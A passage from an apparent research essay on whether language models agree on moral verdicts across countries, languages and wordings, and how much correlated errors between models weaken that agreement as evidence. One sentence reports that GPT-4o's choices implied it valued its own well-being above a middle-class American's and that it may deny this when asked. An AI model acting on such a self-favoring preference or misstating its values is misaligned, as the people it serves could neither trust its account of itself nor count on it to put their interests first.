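In 2024, Xuelin Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Haslett and colleagues. They reported that two American models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, expressed individualist values, while two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie, expressed collectivist ones. But their only human comparison group was 30 Chinese university students, whom they treated as a stand-in for Westerners, assuming that young, educated people are more individualist. The study can suggest that four older models differed, but it can't establish that any of them resembled the public in its own country.

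Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, also conclude that models reflect the country where they were built. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from a debating website. For example, the American models agreed that everyone should have the right and means to decide when and how to die, and the Chinese models disagreed. We would expect this kind of contradiction if models mirror the country where they were built.

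The main comparison used only the statements on which the two groups of models had differed, so it couldn't show how often they agreed. The American models also answered in English and the Chinese models in Chinese, so differences between them could come from the language or the developer. When the researchers used all the statements and looked at each model separately, Qwen matched Chinese survey results well, but DeepSeek resembled the American models in its attitudes to hierarchy. Because the study included only two models per country, a result attributed to Chinese models may come mostly from Qwen.

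The evidence for a difference is much stronger in politics. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in six languages. Each model then rated how favorable its own description was in a new conversation. This method avoids asking directly for an opinion, which might produce a cautious stock answer.

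Models from different regions favored different people. American models working in English viewed Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models working in Chinese did, and viewed Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders less favorably. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. Region still mattered when the researchers averaged over all six languages, so language alone can't explain the differences.

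*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares DeepSeek with four Western models on moral dilemmas. In Mandarin dilemmas about institutions, DeepSeek judged behavior more strictly than the Western models did, with an average acceptability of 2.36 against 2.84. In English, the difference was about half as large. In Mandarin dilemmas about personal relationships, DeepSeek was more permissive than the Western models, though this difference nearly disappeared in a second study. These results depend more on language and subject than they should if they came from a general Chinese outlook, and the paper suggests that content moderation in DeepSeek's Mandarin training is a better explanation.

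### Why would they agree?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the agreement, and these predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Overlapping pretraining text | Models should separate when their text changes |
| Training on other models' outputs | A model should share the peculiarities of the model it learned from |
| Similar company policies | Agreement should grow during fine-tuning and fail where policies differ |
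| Better reasoning | Models should agree more when they think longer, especially about hard questions |

#### Overlapping text

About half of the text on the web is in English, as Haslett and colleagues note, so any company that wants as much text as possible will use a lot of English. Mazeika and colleagues also think overlapping training text is the most likely cause of the convergence they found. The contradictions between talkie and GPT-5.5 fit this explanation, since those two models were trained on very different text.

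Changing the training text of modern models also seems to change their values. Liu, Gu and colleagues report that an ordinary Llama 3 model leaned toward American values, while a version with extra Chinese training leaned strongly toward Chinese ones. Both began with the same American model, so the extra training probably caused the difference. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) reports that the makers of DeepSeek-V2 removed training text that reflected specifically American views, and that the model then did worse on tests of alignment with Americans. But when Haslett and colleagues tested a smaller version of the model, its MFQ-2 answers were still closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's.

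Models also seem to learn less about some populations from their training text. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models estimated how people in 48 countries would answer a moral questionnaire. The estimates were worst for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, and Atari, one of the researchers, said they may be more accurate for countries with a freer press. The models were estimating other people's values, not giving their own moral verdicts.

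Agarwal and Sitaram's results fit this explanation less well, because further training on regional data didn't bring models into line with Indian values. Perhaps there was too little regional data to outweigh the original training text. Overlapping text alone also doesn't explain why better models move away from the average American, unless the people who write most of the web are far from average.

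#### Copying from other models

Companies often train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with GPT models, and DeepSeek's model has sometimes identified itself as GPT-4. If Chinese companies trained on American models' answers, their models could have inherited American values without anyone intending it.

Distillation probably contributes, but the models' moral answers provide little evidence of it. If DeepSeek's verdicts came mainly from GPT models, they should resemble OpenAI's in detail. In Kirgis's comparison, OpenAI's newer models formed their own cluster, while DeepSeek's were nearer the average American. Shared mistakes would be better evidence of copying than shared good answers. Haslett and colleagues also point out that distillation doesn't explain where the original model got its values.

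#### Similar policies

Most developers fine-tune their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on harmlessness could explain why models from both countries rate care so highly. It could also explain why Chinese and American models refuse some of the same questions.

Meta released versions of Llama 3 with and without fine-tuning, which allows a rough check of fine-tuning's effect. According to Liu, Gu and colleagues, the version without fine-tuning leaned less toward American values. Both versions share the same pretraining text, so fine-tuning must have added to the lean. However, the models were simulating survey respondents and may behave differently when giving their own verdicts.

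This explanation also fits the exceptions. Chinese regulations require models to embody socialist values, and American companies have no such rule. Chinese and American models differ more over political leaders and institutions than over lying or casual sex, as we would expect if policy shapes verdicts. Kirgis's finding that models cluster by company fits too, since a company's models share its rules, although they probably also share much of its training data.

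#### Better reasoning

The most interesting possibility for the invariance test is that capable models agree because they reason well, and good reasoning leads to the same conclusions wherever a model is built. That would explain why agreement rises with capability. But larger models are usually also trained on more text and fine-tuned more, so the trend doesn't favor reasoning over the other explanations.

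A better test is to change how much a model reasons and nothing else. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) did this with three American and two Chinese models, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. Each model judged 100 moral scenarios with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and again with more reasoning. Agreement among the five models was 0.78 with the least reasoning and 0.79 with more, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

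With reasoning, the models agreed somewhat more on the 21 scenarios they had disagreed about without it. The average number of agreeing pairs of models, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7. But Madur had selected these scenarios because the models disagreed on them, and almost any change to the procedure would tend to increase agreement on cases chosen that way. Agreement over all 100 scenarios barely changed, so new disagreements among the other 79 probably offset most of the gain. Some models also reasoned only briefly. Claude used an average of 33 tokens per question, while Qwen used 2,639. Longer reasoning might have a larger effect.

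If reasoning were driving the convergence, we would also expect the models to converge on defensible values. Some evidence supports this. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) found that the models least aligned with WEIRD countries, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to give answers that violated human rights. Some models agreed, for example, that a husband should always know where his wife is. The study judged violations against charters from Asia, Africa and the Arab world as well as the Universal Declaration, so the more WEIRD models did better by a standard that was not only Western. But a company rule against sexist answers would have the same effect.

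Other preferences are much harder to defend. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Few moral theories would justify either preference, and probably no company wrote them into its rules. When asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

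Overlapping training text and fine-tuning are the best-supported explanations for the agreement, because changing either one appears to change a model's values. Copying between models probably adds to the agreement, though nobody outside the companies can say how much. Reasoning has the weakest support so far. It may still affect some verdicts, but the agreement between Chinese and American models isn't good evidence that it does.

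## Does one model give the same moral answer in every language and wording?

Comparing models from different companies makes it hard to separate the effects of training text, raters and rules. Putting the same question to one model in several languages avoids this problem. The model's training is the same throughout, so a change of verdict must come from the prompt or from chance. This is also the easiest comparison to run, because it requires no new training.

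We can learn more from a verdict that changes between languages than from one that stays the same. Suppose a model calls the same divorce permissible when asked in Swedish and wrong when asked in Arabic. If the question has one right answer, the model was wrong in at least one language, and it may have treated the language as a clue about its audience. If it gives the same verdict in both, it may be tracking moral truth, or it may have learned its morals mostly from English text and applied them in other languages too.

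A verdict that changes with the language may have causes other than a change of moral view. The language may suggest where the act takes place, so the question should state the place. The model may also understand one language less well than another. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* cites research in which bilingual people also judged dilemmas differently in a foreign language, often giving more weight to consequences.

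### Trolley problems in many languages

In 2024, two teams turned the Moral Machine's self-driving-car dilemmas into text for language models. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 460 dilemmas into 107 languages and tested 19 models, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 (*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, 2024). To reduce refusals, they wrote the start of each answer, up to the point where the model had to name whom the car should save. They calculated how often each model spared humans over pets, more people over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status.

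The models' preferences varied with the language. Their standard deviation across languages ranged from 14.7 for one model to 24.7 for another, apparently in percentage points. The languages fell into four groups based on Llama 3.1 70B's answers. The model gave more weight to animals in Georgian and Filipino than in the other groups, and in Hungarian and Kazakh it had almost no preference for fit people. English, Finnish and Chinese were in the same group, although few theories of culture would predict that.

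Jin and colleagues also measured the distance between a model's six preferences and those of people in the Moral Machine data, on a scale from 0 to 2.45. Llama 3.1 70B's preferences were closer to people's in Chinese (0.38) than in English (0.58) or Spanish (0.68). For most models, the distance did not clearly depend on how many people speak the language.

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, tested models on 6,500 scenarios in ten languages, using the Moral Machine's own translations. They told each model that it was a self-driving car and had to choose between two scenarios by typing "1" or "2". The models' preferences varied by language, and no model reproduced the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters found among people.

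The two studies got very different results for Llama 3 70B. It was among the three models closest to people in Jin and colleagues' study and the furthest from people in Vida and colleagues', where it preferred saving fewer people over more, and pets over humans. The prompts may explain this. Jin and colleagues asked whom to save, while Vida and colleagues asked the model to pick an outcome by number. If Llama gave the number of the group it wanted to save, all its preferences would come out backwards. Vida and colleagues didn't test this, but they suspected their prompt was part of the reason GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to save fewer people in their study and more in an earlier one by Takemoto, who had asked which case was better for autonomous driving.

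### Different verdicts, but not the local ones

If a language brought out the values of its speakers, a model would match Hindi speakers when it answers in Hindi and Russian speakers when it answers in Russian. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in six languages in *One Model, Many Morals*. The current version of their study covers 13 open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. One of their four datasets contains 194 dilemmas in each language, written and judged by its speakers, so translation can't explain the results on that dataset.

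The models matched English speakers' majority choices best, with an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. Spanish followed at 0.63, then Chinese at 0.62, Russian at 0.57, Arabic at 0.47 and Hindi at 0.32.

The lowest scores may reflect a lack of skill more than foreign values. If the two possible answers are equally common, a model that always picks the same one scores 0.33, about what the models scored in Hindi. Larger versions of Qwen3.5 also did much better in Arabic and Hindi than smaller ones, though larger versions of Gemma 4 did not.

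In one of Farid and colleagues' examples, the model seems to have misunderstood the case in Arabic. A person stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. The model called this reasonable in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic, it called the decision unreasonable because the trainer could no longer train effectively, even though that is a reason to stop.

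Farid and colleagues also translated a set of Chinese dilemmas with Chinese answers into the other languages. The models' best score was in Russian, not Chinese, and it was only 0.51, about what guessing would achieve if right and wrong answers were equally common. Scores this low can't show whether Chinese prompts bring out Chinese values.

The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify the explanations of Qwen3.5-27B, their best performer. Qwen appealed mostly to consequences in five languages and mostly to duty in Hindi. They also searched the public training text of another model, OLMo 2, for phrases that matched its answers. For English answers, 97 percent of the matching web pages were in English, and for Chinese answers, 89 percent were in Chinese. They conclude that similar moral reasoning can emerge from different texts.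 But a Chinese phrase will rarely match an English page, so if the model learned a principle in English and expressed it in Chinese, the matching pages would still be mostly Chinese.

#### The language of the reasoning

A model can read a dilemma in one language and reason about it in another. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* tests nine models on every combination of English and Chinese. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents when it read and reasoned in English but sided with them when it did both in Chinese.

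Changing the language of the dilemma shifted the models' verdicts by 3.5 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the reasoning shifted them by 7.2. But the instructions for reasoning in Chinese could include telling the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, so some of the larger shift may come from the assigned identity rather than the language. In Haslett and colleagues' study, stating a nationality had about as much effect as changing the language.

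### Less variation than among people

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people and language models what lesson a story teaches. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 language-country pairs, and translated each summary into all 14 languages. Three people per story and language wrote a moral, for a total of 588. Seven models did the same task, each instructed to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

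Five of the seven models wrote story morals that varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of its 14 morals. The other two models were small and wrote morals that resembled people's less, so Wu and Piper attribute the variety in those morals to poor quality.

The people's morals barely differed by culture, so these results don't show that the models erased cultural differences. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, two people's morals for the same story scored about 0.42 if they wrote in different languages and only 0.011 more if they wrote in the same one. Chance alone could produce such a difference about one time in twenty. Most of the variety came from differences between individuals, and 14 answers from one model will naturally be more alike than answers from 14 people. A better check would be whether the model's morals differ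 more between languages than between repeated attempts in one language.

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 13 survey questions on whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion are justifiable, in the languages that each country's survey had used. The model's answers differed less between WEIRD and other countries than their citizens' answers did. On political violence, however, the model's answers differed more between countries than people's did.

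These results are tentative. Vicario and colleagues tested one older model and used one wording per language. They also assigned the model's Spanish answers to every Spanish-speaking country, so the model answers for Argentina and Chile were identical. They describe the model's views on sex, abortion and euthanasia as stricter than those of people outside WEIRD countries, but also as close to the WEIRD average. These descriptions can't both be true in general, because people in WEIRD countries are more accepting of these acts.

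### Are the differences larger than the noise?

Translating a question also rewords it, so we need to know how much verdicts change when only the wording changes. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B decide who was at fault in 2,939 conflicts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

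When asked the same question again word for word, the models changed their verdicts 4 to 13 percent of the time. Small edits to the story, such as different weather, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, which is within that range. Retelling the same events from a different point of view changed 24.3 percent.

The way of asking mattered even more. The researchers asked for the verdict first, asked for the explanation first, or moved the instructions to a separate system message. Any two of these methods gave the same verdict only about two-thirds of the time. This part of the study used equal numbers of cases from four verdict categories, so it probably included a larger share of ambiguous cases than the forum does. But those cases are relevant here, because verdicts changed most where the model was already inconsistent, and an invariance test needs contested questions, which may often be of this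 kind.

Jin and colleagues also tested rewordings, using two Llama 3 models and 14 languages. Two versions of a dilemma in the same language received different answers 19 percent of the time. In Farid and colleagues' study, which used dilemmas originally written in English, the English and Spanish versions received different verdicts 18 percent of the time, and the English and Chinese versions 21 percent. The studies used different models and questions, so this comparison is rough, but changing the language may cause no more disagreement than rewording a dilemma within one language.

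#### The noise-to-signal ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured this noise for the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They asked 12 models each question ten times in the same words, then in 30 versions that combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. All the prompts were in English. For each model and question, they calculated

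noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers to the repeated question, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 versions. Despite its name, σ_culture measures how much the 12 models' average answers differ. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

For example, Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, rated how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.48 across repeats and 1.37 across rewordings, while the models' averages had a standard deviation of 1.46. The ratio is therefore

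(1.48 + 1.37) / 1.46 = 1.95.

Nguyen and Ahmad could score 117 model-question pairs, and the ratio was above 1 for 49 of them (42 percent). The highest ratio was 5.56, for the Arabic-focused model AceGPT-7B on abortion. Larger models weren't always steadier. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, compared with only two for GPT-4o-mini.

Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, also moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. For comparison, Tao and colleagues had measured a distance of 4.10 units between GPT-4o and Jordan. With neutral instructions, every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place was in the self-expression half of the map. So the general finding that models lean toward self-expression values still holds, but a claim that a model is close to a particular country, such as Finland,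 needs a margin of error.

The ratio is a limited guide to invariance because if all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, σ_culture would be close to zero and even slight noise would produce a huge ratio. It makes more sense for a test across rater pools to compare the noise with the difference between the populations. Australians and Pakistanis differ on divorce by about 5.3 points when their answers are converted to the ten-point scale. Noise like Yi-6B's could hide a small difference between two models but would seldom hide one that large.

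A low ratio doesn't guarantee that a model answers consistently either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of 1.23 / 2.16 = 0.57 on homosexuality, yet on 25 of 29 rewordings it gave a different number than it gave for the first version. The ratio was low because the models differed so much from one another on this question. Many of the changes in Claude's number may have left it on the same side of the midpoint, in which case its verdict stayed the same.

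### How noise can fake both results

Suppose a model approves of an act 70 percent of the time in both Swedish and Arabic. If a researcher asks once in each language, the two verdicts will differ 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the model approves 70 percent of the time in Swedish and 30 percent in Arabic, the two verdicts will match 42 percent of the time. A single pair of answers is therefore weak evidence of whether the model's verdicts depend on the language.

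Averaging many answers doesn't help if the model isn't responding to the question. Three of the models in Vida and colleagues' study chose more or less at random, so on average they had no preference in any language and would look perfectly invariant. They were even closer to human preferences than Llama 3 70B was, because a model with no preferences is never very far from anyone's.

Missing answers can also mislead. Vida and colleagues discarded 38 percent of sessions in Arabic and 1 percent in English because models refused or gave unusable replies. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion in any of the 30 versions. If researchers drop such questions, they may be left with the ones everybody agrees on.

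### How many rewordings and repeats are enough?

Repeating a question reduces the noise from random sampling, but it can't reduce the effect of a particular wording. If a researcher uses k wordings and asks each one n times, the variance of the average answer is

σ_prompt² / k + σ_seed² / (kn).

Only adding more wordings shrinks the first term. The estimates below give the margin of error, at 95 percent confidence, for the gap between two languages. They use Yi-6B's figures for abortion and assume that the noise is similar in both languages and independent between them.

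| Wordings per language | Repeats of each | Answers per language | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.6 points |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4.0 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 3.8 points |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1.3 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 0.7 points |

Asking a question once in each of ten wordings is far more informative than asking it 100 times in one wording. Vicario and colleagues used one wording and ten repeats, so they couldn't measure how much of their margin came from wording. Their margin was probably smaller than 4 points, because GPT-4o-mini is much steadier than Yi-6B on most of these questions, at least in English.

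A researcher can claim that the answers differ only if the gap between them is larger than the margin of error. Asking ten wordings once each would easily detect the gap if a model reproduced the whole 5.3-point difference between Australians and Pakistanis. If the model reproduced only a third of that difference, the gap would be about 1.8 points, about the same as the margin of error.

Showing that the answers are the same takes more data, because a gap too small to detect may not be zero. The researcher has to choose the largest gap that counts as the same, then show that the observed gap plus the margin of error is below that limit. With a limit of one point, 30 wordings with ten repeats each would be enough for Yi-6B if the observed gap is below about 0.3 points.

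Yes-or-no verdicts need larger samples because each answer contains less information. If a model is close to evenly split, asking 30 wordings once in each language gives a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, and reducing that to 8 points takes 300 wordings. A steadier model needs fewer, so a researcher should measure the noise in a small trial before choosing how many wordings to use. When comparing two copies of a model in the same language, the researcher should give both the same wordings, because a wording that pushes both copies in the same direction then has little effect on the gap between them.

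## How much is agreement worth when the judges share sources?

Asking a question in many wordings can show that two models really agree, but not how much their agreement is worth as evidence, because judges who learned from the same source can repeat the same mistake in every wording. This applies to any judges, including raters and whole countries.

Suppose first that the judges share nothing. Five rater pools each give a verdict on an act, each pool is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. All five call the act wrong. The chance of that is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, if the act is wrong, and 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent, if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is

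(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69.

Someone who began with even odds should now be almost 99 percent sure that the act is wrong.

Now add a 50 percent chance that a common cause fixed all five verdicts. All five populations might have adopted the same religion, for example. Let q be the probability of a common cause, c the probability that its verdict is correct, p the accuracy of each pool without it, and n the number of pools. The likelihood ratio for a unanimous verdict is then

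[qc + (1 − q)pⁿ] / [q(1 − c) + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ].

If the common cause is correct half the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.334/0.251, or about 1.3. Someone who starts with even odds should end up only 57 percent sure.

### When more agreement is weaker evidence

When many pools agree, even a small chance of a common cause greatly weakens the evidence their agreement provides. The table gives the likelihood ratio in favor of a unanimous verdict, again assuming that the common cause is correct half the time.

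| Pools that all agree | No common cause | 1% chance of one | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 13 | 11 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 69 | 23 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4,800 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 23 million | 1.2 | 1.01 | 1.002 |

If there is a 10 percent chance that the pools' verdicts have a common cause, agreement among three pools is better evidence that the verdict is right than agreement among five, and agreement among twenty is almost no evidence. Independent pools with 70 percent accuracy seldom all agree, and twenty of them would all reach the right verdict on fewer than one in a thousand questions. Complete agreement therefore makes a common cause more likely, raising its probability from 10 percent to 39 percent after five matching verdicts and to 99 percent after twenty.

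Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated the same effect for police line-ups. In earlier experiments, witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. Gunn and colleagues used these rates and assumed that one line-up in a hundred is biased, so that 90 percent of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can then make guilt 95 percent certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a Talmudic rule that the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in capital cases, had to acquit a defendant whom all its judges found guilty.

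Disagreement can therefore make a majority more convincing. In the model above, a common cause fixes every verdict, so a single dissenting pool rules it out. If nineteen pools out of twenty condemn an act, the likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)¹⁸, or about 4 million, compared with 1.01 if all twenty condemn it. Real common causes are less strict. A religion can shape most of a population's moral views without settling every question, so one dissenting pool usually makes a common cause less likely but doesn't rule it out.

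The assumption that the common cause is right half the time is also only a placeholder. If c is the probability that the common cause is right, the likelihood ratio approaches c/(1 − c) as more pools agree, which is the evidence that the common cause would provide by itself. That limit is 4 if c is 80 percent, but 0.25 if c is 20 percent, in which case unanimous agreement is evidence against the verdict. Nobody has a way to measure c for moral questions, and people who argue about whether widely shared moral attitudes are reliable are in effect arguing about its value.

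### Majority votes

Much of the faith in large panels rests on a result the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If each juror is right more often than not and votes independently, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right majority verdict, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. If each juror is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 84 percent of the time in a jury of five and 97 percent in a jury of 21.

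A common cause limits how accurate a jury can be, whatever its size. If there is a 10 percent chance that such a cause determines every vote, and it leads to the right verdict half the time, the jury can be right at most 95 percent of the time. If the chance is 50 percent, the limit is 75 percent.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared a panel of nine language models with Condorcet's ideal of independent voters. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if most of 100 human readers had chosen it. The models were right about 68 percent of the time, and if their errors had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about 94 percent of the time. The majority was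 right 72.0 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8 percent. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Kohli calculated that independent voters would have been wrong on 0.02 percent of such items.

### The effective number of judges

A standard formula converts a panel of correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors are independent, the average of m judges has variance σ²/m. If instead every pair of errors has correlation r, the average of n judges has variance

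σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Twenty judges whose errors correlate at 0.8 count as 20/16.2, or about 1.2, independent judges. Adding more would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, and that limit is 1.25 here. Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39 and counted as about 2.2. By the same formula, ten human readers counted as 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the set of sentences. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike and reduced their effective number to 1.9.

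The formula describes how precisely the average of the judges' answers estimates something, such as how harmful an act is on a ten-point scale. It assumes the judges are about equally variable, and it uses only the average correlation, which doesn't show whether the correlation is concentrated in a few judges. Suppose three judges out of five always give the same verdict and the other two are independent. The average correlation is 0.3, so the five count as about 2.3. But the three identical judges win every vote, so the majority is right no more often than one judge alone. In experiments with language models, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as the majority became less reliable.

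The effective number is even less reliable for unanimous verdicts. In the example with a 10 percent chance of a common cause, the correlation between two pools' errors is only about 0.13, and twenty pools count as 5.7 independent ones. If 5.7 independent pools of the same accuracy agreed, the likelihood ratio would be about 75. The actual ratio for the twenty pools is 1.01, because a rare common cause adds little to the average correlation but explains nearly every case in which all twenty agree. Estimating what unanimity is worth therefore requires an estimate of how often all the judges fail together, which the correlation between pairs doesn't measure.

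### Measured correlations between models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models and measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one test, with three wrong options per question, they chose the same one 60 percent of the time, while picking a wrong option at random would give 33 percent. On a harder test, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

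Using models from different companies did little to stop them from giving the same wrong answers. On the first test, sharing a developer raised two models' rate of agreement on questions they both got wrong by about 2 percentage points, while a typical increase in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5. Kim and colleagues also found two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a connection. These percentages aren't correlations, so they can't be used in the formula for the effective number of judges.

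Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, calculated how strongly the forecasting errors of three AI models were correlated. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability that the answer would be yes for 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Removing the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training left the average correlation almost unchanged. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

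The forecasting figures probably overstate how much bias the models share. An error here is the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Two perfect forecasters who both gave a surprising event a 10 percent chance would both be off by 0.9 when it happened. Over many questions their errors would correlate perfectly, although neither had made a mistake. Some of the 0.74 to 0.82 correlation must come from such surprises. The human figures come from earlier research, so the difference between models and people may partly reflect differences in the questions asked.

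Later models also share errors. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three counted as only about 1.4 independent judges. Small models with downloadable weights made more errors, but these correlated with the strongest models' errors at only 0.07. Adding five of these weaker models to a panel of six strong ones made the panel more independent, raising its effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority of all eleven was right slightly less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

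A model's confidence doesn't reliably reveal an error it shares with other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku both got 15 wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice as often as expected by chance. The models were usually confident in the wrong answers they shared.

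Agreement between models can still be useful when they rarely share errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that consensus can check reasoning better than a model trained to judge each step. Its panel agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to only six of 198 questions. The researchers excluded two of these and traced the other four to a convention or rule of thumb that every model had followed, such as reporting a chemical quantity per mole. They could identify the six questions only because they had the right answers.

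### Shared error or easy questions?

Two models that fail on the same questions may have learned the same falsehoods, or the questions may be so hard that any model would fail on them.

Jo and colleagues proved that the pattern of agreement can never settle this by itself. However strongly a set of models' right and wrong answers are correlated, accounting for some hidden property of the questions would make the models independent. The proof sorts the questions by which models got them right. With two models, there are four types of question: both right, both wrong, only the first right, and only the second right. Within a type, each model's result is fixed, so there is no variation left to correlate. The same argument works for any number of models, with 2ᵐ types for m models.

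Some of these types would be absurd as explanations, such as "questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong", which isn't a kind of difficulty in any ordinary sense. So the analyst has to decide beforehand which properties of a question are acceptable explanations for agreement, and different decisions can lead to opposite conclusions. Jo and colleagues gave each question a single difficulty score in data that Kim and colleagues had also used. The excess agreement then shrank substantially and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

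That result doesn't show that the models were independent, because the difficulty scores came from the models' own failures. Shared error is hardest to detect when every available model has the same blind spot, because the questions that expose it will look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analyzing OpenAI's models alone. The correlations between them became indistinguishable from noise, then reappeared as the researchers added models from other developers.

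Kohli measured the difficulty of each sentence independently of the models, by how much 100 human readers disagreed about it. Sorting the sentences into three levels of difficulty explained only 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, and ten levels explained 13.5 percent. The models' errors therefore overlapped a good deal more than they would if the models only tended to fail where people find the question hard.

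### Moral verdicts have no answer key

All these studies needed a list of right answers to identify errors. For moral questions, the closest thing is a set of cases almost everyone considers settled, such as whether torture for fun is wrong. But models rarely get those cases wrong, so they provide almost no errors to correlate. On the contested cases that an invariance test needs, researchers can tell whether two models agree, but not whether both are mistaken.

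People's judgments can't serve as an answer key for moral questions. On 300 pairs of answers from a dataset about safety, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of GPT, Claude and Grok. These models matched the dataset's preferred answer only 71 percent of the time, so they often departed from it together. The correlation could be evidence of a common bias, but if some of the dataset's labels were wrong, it could also be evidence that the models track moral truth, since models that do would reject the same mistaken labels.

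Researchers could use the correlation between models' errors on factual questions as a rough guide. If the moral errors of the 20 Chinese and American models that Haslett and colleagues tested also correlated at 0.56, the 20 models would count as about 1.7 independent judges. But we don't know whether moral errors are more or less alike than factual ones. We can't use the correlation of 0.939 that Zhang, Chen and colleagues found between models' rankings of imaginary people to estimate this, because it reflects correct agreement as well as shared errors. Two models that both ranked everyone perfectly would have a correlation of 1 and no errors.

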